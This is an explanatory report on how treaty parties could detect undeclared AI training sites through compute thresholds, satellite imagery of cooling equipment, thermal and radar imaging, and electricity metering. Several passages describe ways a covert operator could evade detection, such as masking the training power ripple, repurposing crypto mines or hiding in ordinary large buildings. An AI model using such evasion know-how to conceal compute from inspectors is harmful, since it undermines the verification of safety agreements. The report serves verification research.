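# Using advanced AI to find covert AI training projects

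## What a covert AI project is and what it takes to find one

A covert AI project is AI development that exceeds an agreed limit and that its operator hides from the parties entitled to know about it. The operator could be a government, one of its agencies, or a company that also hides the work from its own government. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would set such a limit by capping the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. If a state joined such an agreement, the other parties would want to know whether it was using undeclared chips to train a model above the cap.

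In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They expect every party to want assurance that the others run no secret AI projects, so they would have intelligence and police agencies combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers' tips and inspections. Much of that work is reading large amounts of material and noticing what doesn't fit. An AI analyst, meaning an advanced AI system that searches, combines and interprets intelligence data and reports conclusions, might do it better than people can. How much it could add depends first on how large a covert project has to be.

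### Training runs, chips and megawatts

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During a training run, computers feed the model text or other data, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The result is a file that someone can copy onto a few disks and carry out of the building.

The size of a run is measurable in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

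C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations that hardware performs each second.

Chips differ in computing capacity, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A site with n H100e needs about C / (n × 4 × 10^14) seconds to finish a run of C operations.

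We can estimate a project's electricity use and chip costs from its chip count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100e at about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt per chip. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. Four sizes of site serve as reference points.

| Site | Power | Chip cost, 2025 prices | Time for 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
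| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | $3 million | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | $31 million | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | $310 million | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | $3 billion | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

These figures are rough, and most corrections to them make a project easier to hide. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some training runs now use. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a modern site of 10,000 H100e draws less than 10 megawatts. The chips also don't have to be in one place, since distributed training spreads a single run across several networked sites.

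### Where the limit sits

A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which an agreement's rules apply. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a numerical cap on the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) sets the cap at 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) set it at 10^27. Three of the four also require a license or monitoring for smaller runs, starting at 10^22 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft and at 10^25 in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

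These limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes how small a site the search must be able to find. With a limit of 10^27, only the largest site in the table could break the rule within a year, and it would draw as much power as a small city. With a limit of 10^24, a site of 100 H100e could break it in under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility of that size fits inside a 12-meter container.

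Miotti and Aguirre also limit a site's computing speed, and at 10^15 operations a second per chip, their thresholds correspond to the same four sizes. Miotti's licensing tier begins at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100e, and the ban begins at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100e. Aguirre's tiers begin at about 1,000 and 100,000 H100e. Scher and colleagues are much stricter, allowing no more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which suggests they wanted a wide margin.

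They chose such a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve. The limit would already have covered well-known models. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these improvements in algorithms and data to force any threshold down over time, so a search that works in an agreement's first year might not work in its fifth.

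A training run can also finish before investigators confirm it is happening. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips could repeat DeepSeek-R1's computation in about twelve days. If investigators took three months to confirm their suspicions, they would finish long after someone had copied the model's weights. They can't count on catching the run, so in practice they have to find the site, ideally while it is under construction.

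### Missing chips, a location, a use and a proof

Finding a covert AI project involves at least four tasks, and an agency can succeed at one of them and make no progress on the rest.

An agency can tell that chips are missing without knowing where they are. It does this with a material balance, which compares the number of chips produced with the number whose location or owner is known. The gap is an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate from public data is that on the order of a million AI chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Many of those presumably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has listed, so a gap doesn't establish a violation.

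Locating a site means narrowing the suspicion to a particular building. Searchers look for signatures, which are observable traces, such as cooling equipment or a steady electrical load, that help distinguish a data center from other things. If searchers accept weaker signatures, they will have fewer misses, where they pass over a covert site, but more false alarms, where they flag an innocent one. With very many buildings to consider, even a low rate of false alarms produces a long list of innocent suspects.

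Then someone has to establish what the building is for. A data center that trains a forbidden model can look the same from outside as one that runs an existing model for customers (inference). The building may not even be an AI site, since Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw large, steady loads. If the agreement limits training runs, the accuser must show what computation the chips performed. Scher and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty with a rule that makes any large enough cluster outside a monitored facility a breach, whatever its chips are doing. The accuser still has to show that the building contains AI chips. A covert project might also sit inside a declared data center, where everybody knows the location and only the use is in dispute.

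Proving the case to others is a separate problem, because an intelligence agency may be quite sure of its conclusion but unable to reveal the informant or intercepted call behind it. The accused state will have an innocent explanation ready, and third countries will have to decide whom to believe before they agree to sanctions or stronger measures. Scher and colleagues would support separate verification efforts by the United States and China, so that each government could check for itself. That helps those two governments trust the evidence, but it does less to convince other countries. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but leave open what response should follow.

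### Collection, analysis and access

Collection obtains data about the world, and analysis draws conclusions from that data. A more capable AI analyst improves analysis directly but can help with collection only indirectly, for example by working out which valley a satellite should photograph next week. If no satellite passed overhead while trucks delivered the cooling equipment, the site makes its own electricity, and nobody who works there has talked, then the relevant record may not exist, and better analysis cannot recover it. But agencies also collect a great deal of data that no person ever reads, and some of the evidence against a covert project could already be in an archive. How much AI can help depends largely on which of these situations is more common.

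Collection also depends on what the target state permits. Some methods work without its cooperation, such as satellites and intercepts. These are called national technical means, a term from the arms control treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the 1970s. Koopmanschap and Barten sort search methods by the access they need. Satellites need no access, drones and aircraft need airspace that the state can close, and monitoring electricity records requires the cooperation of utilities. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the suspected building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't search a whole country.

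In an inspection, people enter the building with the state's consent. Under an agreement that allows challenge inspections, a party can demand a visit at short notice to a site that the other state has not declared. Inspectors can open the racks and count the chips, which answers questions that a photograph of the roof can't. But they can visit only a limited number of sites. Remote analysis can help choose those sites, and a better list of suspects makes each visit more likely to find a covert project.

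### Why a lead in AI might matter

An agreement might stop most frontier AI development but let one project continue, perhaps under joint control. That project would probably have the most capable AI systems in the world, and therefore the most capable AI analyst. This arrangement is attractive because the project could protect its lead by using its AI to find anyone trying to catch up in secret, and it might need fewer intrusive inspections to do so.

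More advanced AI gives the searchers an advantage in analyzing evidence, but the hider has considerable control over what evidence there is to collect. Hiding may also take less skill than searching, so a covert project with older models could still plan its deliveries and cover story competently. Finally, others may not accept the verdict, because whoever owns the sanctioned project has an interest in it.

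Not every agreement would create such a lead. Scher and colleagues propose one that would forbid everyone to train above 10^24 FLOP but leave current AI applications in use. Searchers and hiders might then start with much the same tools, and any advantage would have to come from better data or more computing power for the analysis. Assuming that the sanctioned project has the best analyst therefore favors the searchers.

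### The position in December 2026

No agreement to limit training is in force, and Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will did not exist for the one they proposed. But the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At a summit in Washington the same week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

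Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*). Afterwards, he stressed that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 28 that neither government had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

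These undertakings are voluntary. The reported terms do not cap the size of a training run, require either state to declare its data centers, or provide for a search for undeclared ones. An incident channel carries only what a government decides to report, so it is of little use against a project that government is hiding.

The United States restricts China's access to chips unilaterally. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities can rent in overseas data centers. These controls give the United States a reason to track where chips go, but no reason for China to help. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss import duties and the tariff truce.

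## What satellites can see of an AI data center

A search for undeclared sites would probably begin with satellites, which can photograph any country without its permission. They are also well suited to spotting AI data centers. A building full of AI chips turns nearly all of its electricity into heat and has to release that heat outdoors, so its cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or along the walls. The building also needs a large power connection and a backup power source.

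Most of the public work uses optical images, which are photographs taken in visible and near-infrared light. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. In a 10-meter image, each pixel is about as wide as a house, and only large changes such as a newly cleared field stand out. In a 30-centimeter image, an analyst can count the fans on a cooling unit. The European Space Agency provides free 10-meter images from its Sentinel-2 satellites. Commercial suppliers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Even at the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost around $140 million. A government could afford that, but a research group has to choose which areas to photograph.

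### The equipment around the building

The data hall, which houses the chips, is the least distinctive part of a site. It is usually the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof that reflects sunlight and leaves room for ventilation equipment. Many warehouses also fit this description, but the Federation of American Scientists distinguishes them by looking along the walls, where a warehouse has little besides trucks and loading bays. Half-meter resolution is enough to do this and to see most of the equipment around a data hall.

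Cooling equipment is the best clue. Cooling towers are rectangular blocks with large round fans on top, each several feet across. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, are long boxes with many smaller fans. Seeing those fans requires a resolution of 30 centimeters or better. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of sight.

Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in evenly spaced rows beside the hall. From above, they look like thin, pale rectangles and can be mistaken for shipping containers. Unlike chillers, they have no fans, and some have visible exhaust stacks.

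A substation lowers the voltage of power from the grid. In the United States, it is typically an open gray lot with steel frames, transformers and cables. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, operators may put the whole substation indoors, and in China it often sits inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out. An analyst trained on American sites could easily overlook these indoor substations. An analyst could also assume that a substation next to a data hall powers the hall when it actually serves a nearby factory.

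Some data centers generate their own electricity with gas turbines, which are larger than backup generators and have cylindrical exhaust stacks that look like circles from overhead. The absence of turbines is only weak evidence against a data center, since the power plant may be many miles away. Fences and gates are visible at resolutions better than a meter, but so many industrial sites have them that they do little to identify a data center.

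Any one of these features could belong to another kind of site, so analysts look for several together. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that maps the world's AI data centers, uses the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

### Watching a site go up

Construction is far easier to follow than operation, because a finished data center looks much the same from one month to the next. Construction also lasts long enough to show up in even occasional images. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and cladding. They install the cooling equipment and substations near the end. Land clearing is visible even in the free 10-meter images. During the foundation stage, analysts can sometimes see how many rows of computer racks a hall will hold, before the roof hides them.

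Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its data center directory, tracks one site in Nebraska this way. Epoch AI had only five high-resolution images, along with coarser images and a draft air permit.

| Date | What the analysts saw or inferred | Estimated AI compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | Land clearing begins | none |
| April 2024 | Building 1 probably running, six months after its roof was complete | 40,000 H100e |
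| July 2024 | Three cooling towers in place at Building 2 | 40,000 H100e |
| November 2024 | Building 2 running, cooling towers just finished | 88,000 H100e |
| March 2025 | Roof started on Building 3 | 88,000 H100e |
| October 2025 | Building 3 has its generators, and fans on two cooling towers; more land cleared to the south | 88,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | Building 3 almost complete | 88,000 H100e |
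| June 2026 | Building 3 probably running | 199,000 H100e |

Almost two and a half years passed between the first land clearing and the first working building. Building 3 took about 20 months from foundation to operation. Construction gives satellites far more time to detect a project than the training run would. But the analysts inferred the dates in the table for when buildings started operating. They saw finished roofs and equipment and assumed that the computers followed.

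The Federation of American Scientists tested how well satellite images matched a data center owner's statements. Khazna Data Centers, an Emirati company, announced in October 2024 that it was building a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supported this claim. It showed the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth.

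Khazna's next claim was wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and the steel frame was still only nearing completion in an image from August 22. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase. It had first promised that the center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the initial phase, which fits the images much better.

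So an outsider with cheap images can catch a company exaggerating. The people running a covert project would instead conceal what they were building, and they wouldn't announce its location as Khazna did. For finding covert projects, the most relevant image in the series may be the earliest, from May 2024, five months before the announcement. It shows two fenced construction yards, some vehicles and a few white storage units, and nobody could have told from it alone that a data center was coming.

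### From cooling fans to chips

Once analysts have found a site, they want to know how much computing it can do. Epoch AI usually has little direct information about a site's power use, its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The group instead estimates the power from the cooling equipment, then the number of chips from the power.

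The first step is to count the cooling units and their fans and to measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit. Epoch AI collected the specifications of several hundred cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them, which predicts how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. The group then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

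IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove.

The second step divides this power among the chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. IT overhead, which the group sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside those servers. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a server with eight of them at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 gives roughly 1.45 kilowatts per chip, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power can support about 69,000 H100s. The per-chip figure is higher than the usual rule of one kilowatt because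 it uses the equipment's maximum rating, and real jobs draw less.

Epoch AI warns that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate, because capacity depends on how the owner runs the cooling units, including the fan speed, which a photograph doesn't show. Errors have been smaller at sites where Epoch had another way to estimate power. There, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, it tuned the model partly on those same sites, so errors at new sites could be larger.

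One building at the Omaha site provides a check on the model's estimate of cooling capacity. The analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the standard conversion. The two figures match closely, but both are far higher than the 79 megawatts of IT power that the Epoch AI entry for the site gives for each finished building. Spare cooling capacity might explain the difference. Even so, a correct fan count can still leave the building's electricity use uncertain.

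Misidentifying cooling equipment causes larger errors than misjudging the fan speed. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on the standard Amazon Web Services building, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. That would help searchers, though a covert project could accept a less efficient layout.

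Other records often narrow the range. For a site in Abilene, Texas, the group had six estimates of the power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. But some of those estimates came from reports by the companies involved. A hidden project would publish nothing, so analysts would have to rely on what they could see.

The Federation of American Scientists' second case study was Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that the AI company xAI built to hold 200,000 chips. Satellite images show three substations. The local utility had already published the capacity of two of them, 8 megawatts and 150 megawatts. The third was about the same size as the larger one, so the Federation inferred another 150 megawatts, for a total of 308. That is close to the utility's own figure of 300 megawatts for the whole site. Cooling equipment alone gave a much wider range of 200 to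 500 megawatts. The substation estimate was more precise, but it depended on capacities the utility had published, and it wasn't a blind test because the utility's total was already public.

Colossus is also the closest example so far of using overhead images to enforce a limit. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines. The Federation argues that satellite images could also have shown the original 35.

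### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing infrastructure behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image of a roof. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that no optical image can show what is inside a building, but replies that images can still confirm what exists on the ground, show how construction is going and allow a broad estimate of capacity.

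The objection about power is somewhat weaker now, because the cooling model has often been roughly right. The objection about chips still stands. At Omaha, Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 and Building 3 each have 79 megawatts of IT power, but Building 1 holds 40,000 H100e and Building 3, which opened two years later with newer chips, holds 111,000. Epoch expects a fifth building with the same power to add about 400,000 in 2028. For these computing figures, the analysts relied on knowing that Google owns the site and on estimating which chips it was installing at the time, rather than on the images. Without knowing who owned a building or where its chips came from, they could have been wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of three.

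Whether that is a serious problem depends on the rule. Under Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit, an undeclared AI data center with 79 megawatts of IT power would be illegal whichever chips it used. Under Aguirre's ban, Building 1 would be well below the limit of about 100,000 H100e and Building 3 just above it, but satellite images couldn't show which building was over the limit.

### Whether the site is running

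Optical images sometimes show signs that a data center has been switched on. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* concludes that one building was operating, based on colored smears across its cooling fans. Many imaging satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade leaves a colored trace.

Thermal infrared images show more directly whether equipment is running. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works at night and can distinguish a running chiller from an idle one. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images, published one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. Some of the chillers and transformers were warm and others were cold, which showed what parts of the site were in use. A construction timeline can't show this. An inspector could use thermal images to work out when a suspicious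 building started operating, or to check that an owner had shut down a site under an agreement.

The heat from a bitcoin mine looks the same from orbit as the heat from an AI data center.

Thermal imaging also has practical limits. One 3.5-meter pixel covers as much ground as more than a hundred 30-centimeter pixels in a photograph, so a thermal image can show that a bank of chillers is warm but can't resolve the individual fans. Clouds block infrared light much as they do visible light. A dark roof in summer sun gets hot whether or not anything is running underneath, and most large buildings shed some heat through their ventilation. Taking images at night reduces the effect of the sun, but heat from ventilation can still show up.

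Coverage has also been sparse. The Rockdale image came from HotSat-1, whose camera had failed before SatVu released the picture, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. The replacement reached orbit in March 2026. SatVu has spoken of up to 20 passes a day over a given place, but DataCentreNews UK reported that this would require a future constellation. If only one satellite is watching, a data center operator who knows its schedule might be able to reduce the load before each pass.

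Close-up thermal images are better than satellite photographs at showing whether a data center is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, which sells monitoring services, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were all in place but cold, so SynMax concluded that the unit wasn't running. In a satellite photograph, it would have looked ready for use. But an uncooperative country wouldn't allow drone flights over its data centers.

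Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works in darkness, and it can also see through cloud and vegetation (S&P Global, 2026). In a region with long rainy seasons, it could reveal earthworks and new buildings months before a satellite could take a clear photograph. It doesn't measure heat and can't see through a roof. The Federation of American Scientists lists its value for tracking data centers as a question for further research. The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Must Build the Ultimate Multi-Modal Foundation Model* argues that thermal and radar data together could expose missile sites that camouflage hides from ordinary cameras. The article describes this as a likely benefit of a system that the United States has yet to build. The same approach might also work for data centers.

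### Finding a site nobody has announced

The examples so far began with a known address. Finding a building that its owner never mentioned is much harder. The public record on such searches is encouraging but easy to misread.

Epoch AI launched its map in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. These held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, or around 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites and 44 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly.

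A small team tripled its coverage in about a year using mostly public sources, even as the total to be covered kept growing. The 54 percent it has not covered is not necessarily hidden, because the team works through the largest sites first, generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and has only recently expanded beyond the United States. An intelligence agency with more people and better satellites would surely cover more.

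But the group finds most of its sites by starting from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases, rather than by scanning the Earth. It then uses images to find the exact spot. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, the analysts looked through images of the county until they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Another time, they were looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. In both cases the images revealed buildings that weren't on the map, but only after a written source had narrowed the search to a small area. To find a covert project, analysts would have to narrow the search some other way.

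Epoch AI also acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing. This gap is minor for a commercial map, but sites below 100 megawatts are most of the ones that matter in a search under an agreement, because a 10-megawatt site could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful still. It judges that finding even a very large data center from scratch may not be feasible, because the buildings vary so much and can look generic. It also describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, because it lacks training images and a reliable way to rule out other industrial buildings.

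In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tried to recognize data centers in satellite images with a classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this result that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, although they caution that the figure rests on a single analysis. Parshall also treats sites above about 10 megawatts as readily detectable. The test supports a much weaker claim. The classifier missed every small site, and the largest it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the sample can't have included any sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The real limit could be anywhere in that range, or above it for designs not in the sample.

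A classifier can also get a perfect score on a small sample and still have a high miss rate. If it finds 10 large sites out of 10, its true miss rate could be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it finds 30 out of 30, the rate could be nearly 10 percent. These calculations assume that the test sites resemble the ones investigators are looking for, and here they didn't, because nobody had tried to conceal them. A classifier that finds every site may also raise many false alarms.

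The cooling equipment provides a better argument for a limit near 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100e would need them, but the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building would look strange to any competent analyst, human or AI.

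The cooling equipment at a 1-megawatt data center doesn't have to look unusual, because a site of that size can use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1-megawatt site can use packaged air-conditioning units, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have. Higher-resolution images wouldn't help much at these sizes, because ordinary buildings use the same kinds of equipment.

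Higher compute limits make the search easier. Parshall calculates that reaching 10^27 FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s at a single site, with at least 4,000 square meters for the chips and another 1,000 for cooling. Even then, the cooling equipment stands out only if it is unusual for a building of that size or type. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters already have a cooling tower, so a project could move into one of them and run its cooling without looking unusual.

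## What electricity use reveals

Nearly all of a data center's electricity ends up as heat, so a site that draws 10 megawatts also has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs. Its operator can move or spread out the power supply and the heat, for example by burying the power cable, splitting the chips among several buildings or piping warm water into a river, but can't eliminate either. The operator also can't store the heat and release it when nobody is monitoring the site, because absorbing one day's heat by warming water by 10°C would take about 20,000 cubic meters of water, or eight Olympic pools.

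A covert training project always leaves a physical trace, but that trace may not be detectable. For example, 10 megawatts of waste heat would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic meters a second by only about 0.02°C. Electricity is easier to track than heat because it is usually metered for billing.

### A flat load with a fast ripple

Most businesses use more power by day than at night, but a training site runs around the clock because idle chips waste money. Engineers measure how steady demand is by the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Parshall puts it at about 0.5 for a typical business, while a site that trains continuously would be close to 1. An operator could imitate office hours by shutting down for half the day, but would then need twice as many chips to finish on time.

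A meter that records every 15 minutes shows the load from a training run as a nearly flat line. A faster meter can also show the whole site's power rising and falling with each training step, because in ordinary training all the chips compute at once and then draw less power while they exchange results. The chips in a data center that answers customers' requests don't share a cycle like this.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to detect this ripple. They assumed a cycle of about one second. The rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so they borrowed a sonar method for tracking a changing frequency. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Of the eight ways they tried to hide the ripple, only drastically varying the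 amount of work in each step defeated the method. That hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale training, it also took between two and almost four times the normal amount of computation to reach the same result.

These results are promising for checking a declared data center, where inspectors could install their own meter, but less useful for finding a hidden one. Other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger the detector, and a large enough energy store could erase the ripple. The one-second cycle is also an assumption. Parshall used power logs from three real training jobs, which cycled every 10 to 16 seconds. That is slower than the range Kimpson and colleagues searched, though inspectors could widen the range.

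Parshall added those logs to real meter readings from the Caltech campus. Grid power arrives on three wires, called phases. When a 16-chip cluster drew all its power from one phase, its ripple stood out at the building's main meter and usually further up the grid. When the load was spread evenly over all three phases, as is normal for large equipment, the ripple was often undetectable at the building's meter and usually undetectable further up the grid.

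### Who has the readings

Power flows from the transmission network through substations to feeders, the lines that each supply a neighborhood or a group of businesses, and then to individual customers. A covert site is easiest to notice on its own meter, because each step up the grid mixes its demand with more ordinary demand. A 16-chip cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, including its cooling. On a Caltech meter carrying about a megawatt, the ordinary load jumped by more than that, 30 to 53 kilowatts, about once a day.

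| Evidence | What it shows | Who has it | Available without the state's help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer meter records | One site's use, often every 15 minutes or hour | Utility | Only by spying |
| Feeder and substation readings | Total load of an area | Utility or grid operator | Only by spying |
| Power lines and substations | Roughly how much a site could draw | Anyone with satellite images | Yes, unless buried or indoors |
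| Grid frequency | Changes in the balance of supply and demand, without a location | Anyone with a sensor on the grid | Yes |
| Local voltage | Changes in nearby load | Utility, or anyone with a sensor nearby | Only with a sensor close to the site |
| Fuel deliveries | Possible generation on the site | Fuel suppliers and carriers | Partly, from images of trucks and tanks |

Frequency is the easiest grid reading for an outsider to take, because it is almost the same everywhere on an interconnected grid. A foreign embassy could record it from a wall socket. When a large load switches on, the frequency dips slightly. But on a grid that carries 1,000 gigawatts, a 10-megawatt site accounts for one part in 100,000 of the load, and ordinary customers cause much larger changes in demand all the time.

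Transmission lines are more useful. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out that even public satellite images show the lines serving large industrial plants. An operator could bury a line, but the digging would be slow and visible. But a line shows only how much power a site could receive, not how much it uses.

The records of actual use mostly belong to the suspected state or to companies it controls. Parshall assumes that investigators can trust the grid data, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company on its own territory, but not when the government is hiding the site. Scher and colleagues argue that states would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. A cheating state could share falsified data, but the data would have to be consistent. If the state deleted one customer's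 consumption, the feeder reading would exceed the sum of the remaining customers' meters, so it would have to alter the feeder reading too, and then the reading at the substation above it.

Utilities already use this kind of comparison, called an energy balance, to find stolen power. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that the theft involved about 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80 percent and credits its smart-meter program as a whole. Much of the reduction came from simpler checks on meters and transformers, because the comparison across feeders came late.

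The precedent applies less well to a covert AI project that pays for its electricity. An energy balance compares the electricity supplied with the electricity billed, so it finds only power that nobody has paid for. Parshall acknowledges that almost all the known cases involved theft or a business on a household account, which gave the utility its own reason to investigate. A utility would look into a paying commercial customer only if a regulator asked for a search.

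China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining is a less encouraging case. In June 2021 officials in Sichuan ordered the closure of 26 projects that the state grid company had flagged, and in September the national planning agency ordered a search for abnormal electricity use. According to mining-pool data cited by Parshall, 22 percent of the world's Bitcoin computing was still in China that month. The search had only just begun, and some local officials may have tolerated the mines. Even so, the government had not been able to shut down the mines quickly despite controlling the grid. These miners were also hiding from the government rather than working for it.

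### What else draws power like this

Few sites in any country draw 100 megawatts or more, and most of them are well known. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to a covert AI project, since they are also buildings full of chips running day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 count by the US Energy Information Administration of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest reach 500 megawatts. A mine already has the power connection that a covert project needs, and its owner could replace the mining machines with AI chips without changing the site's power use.

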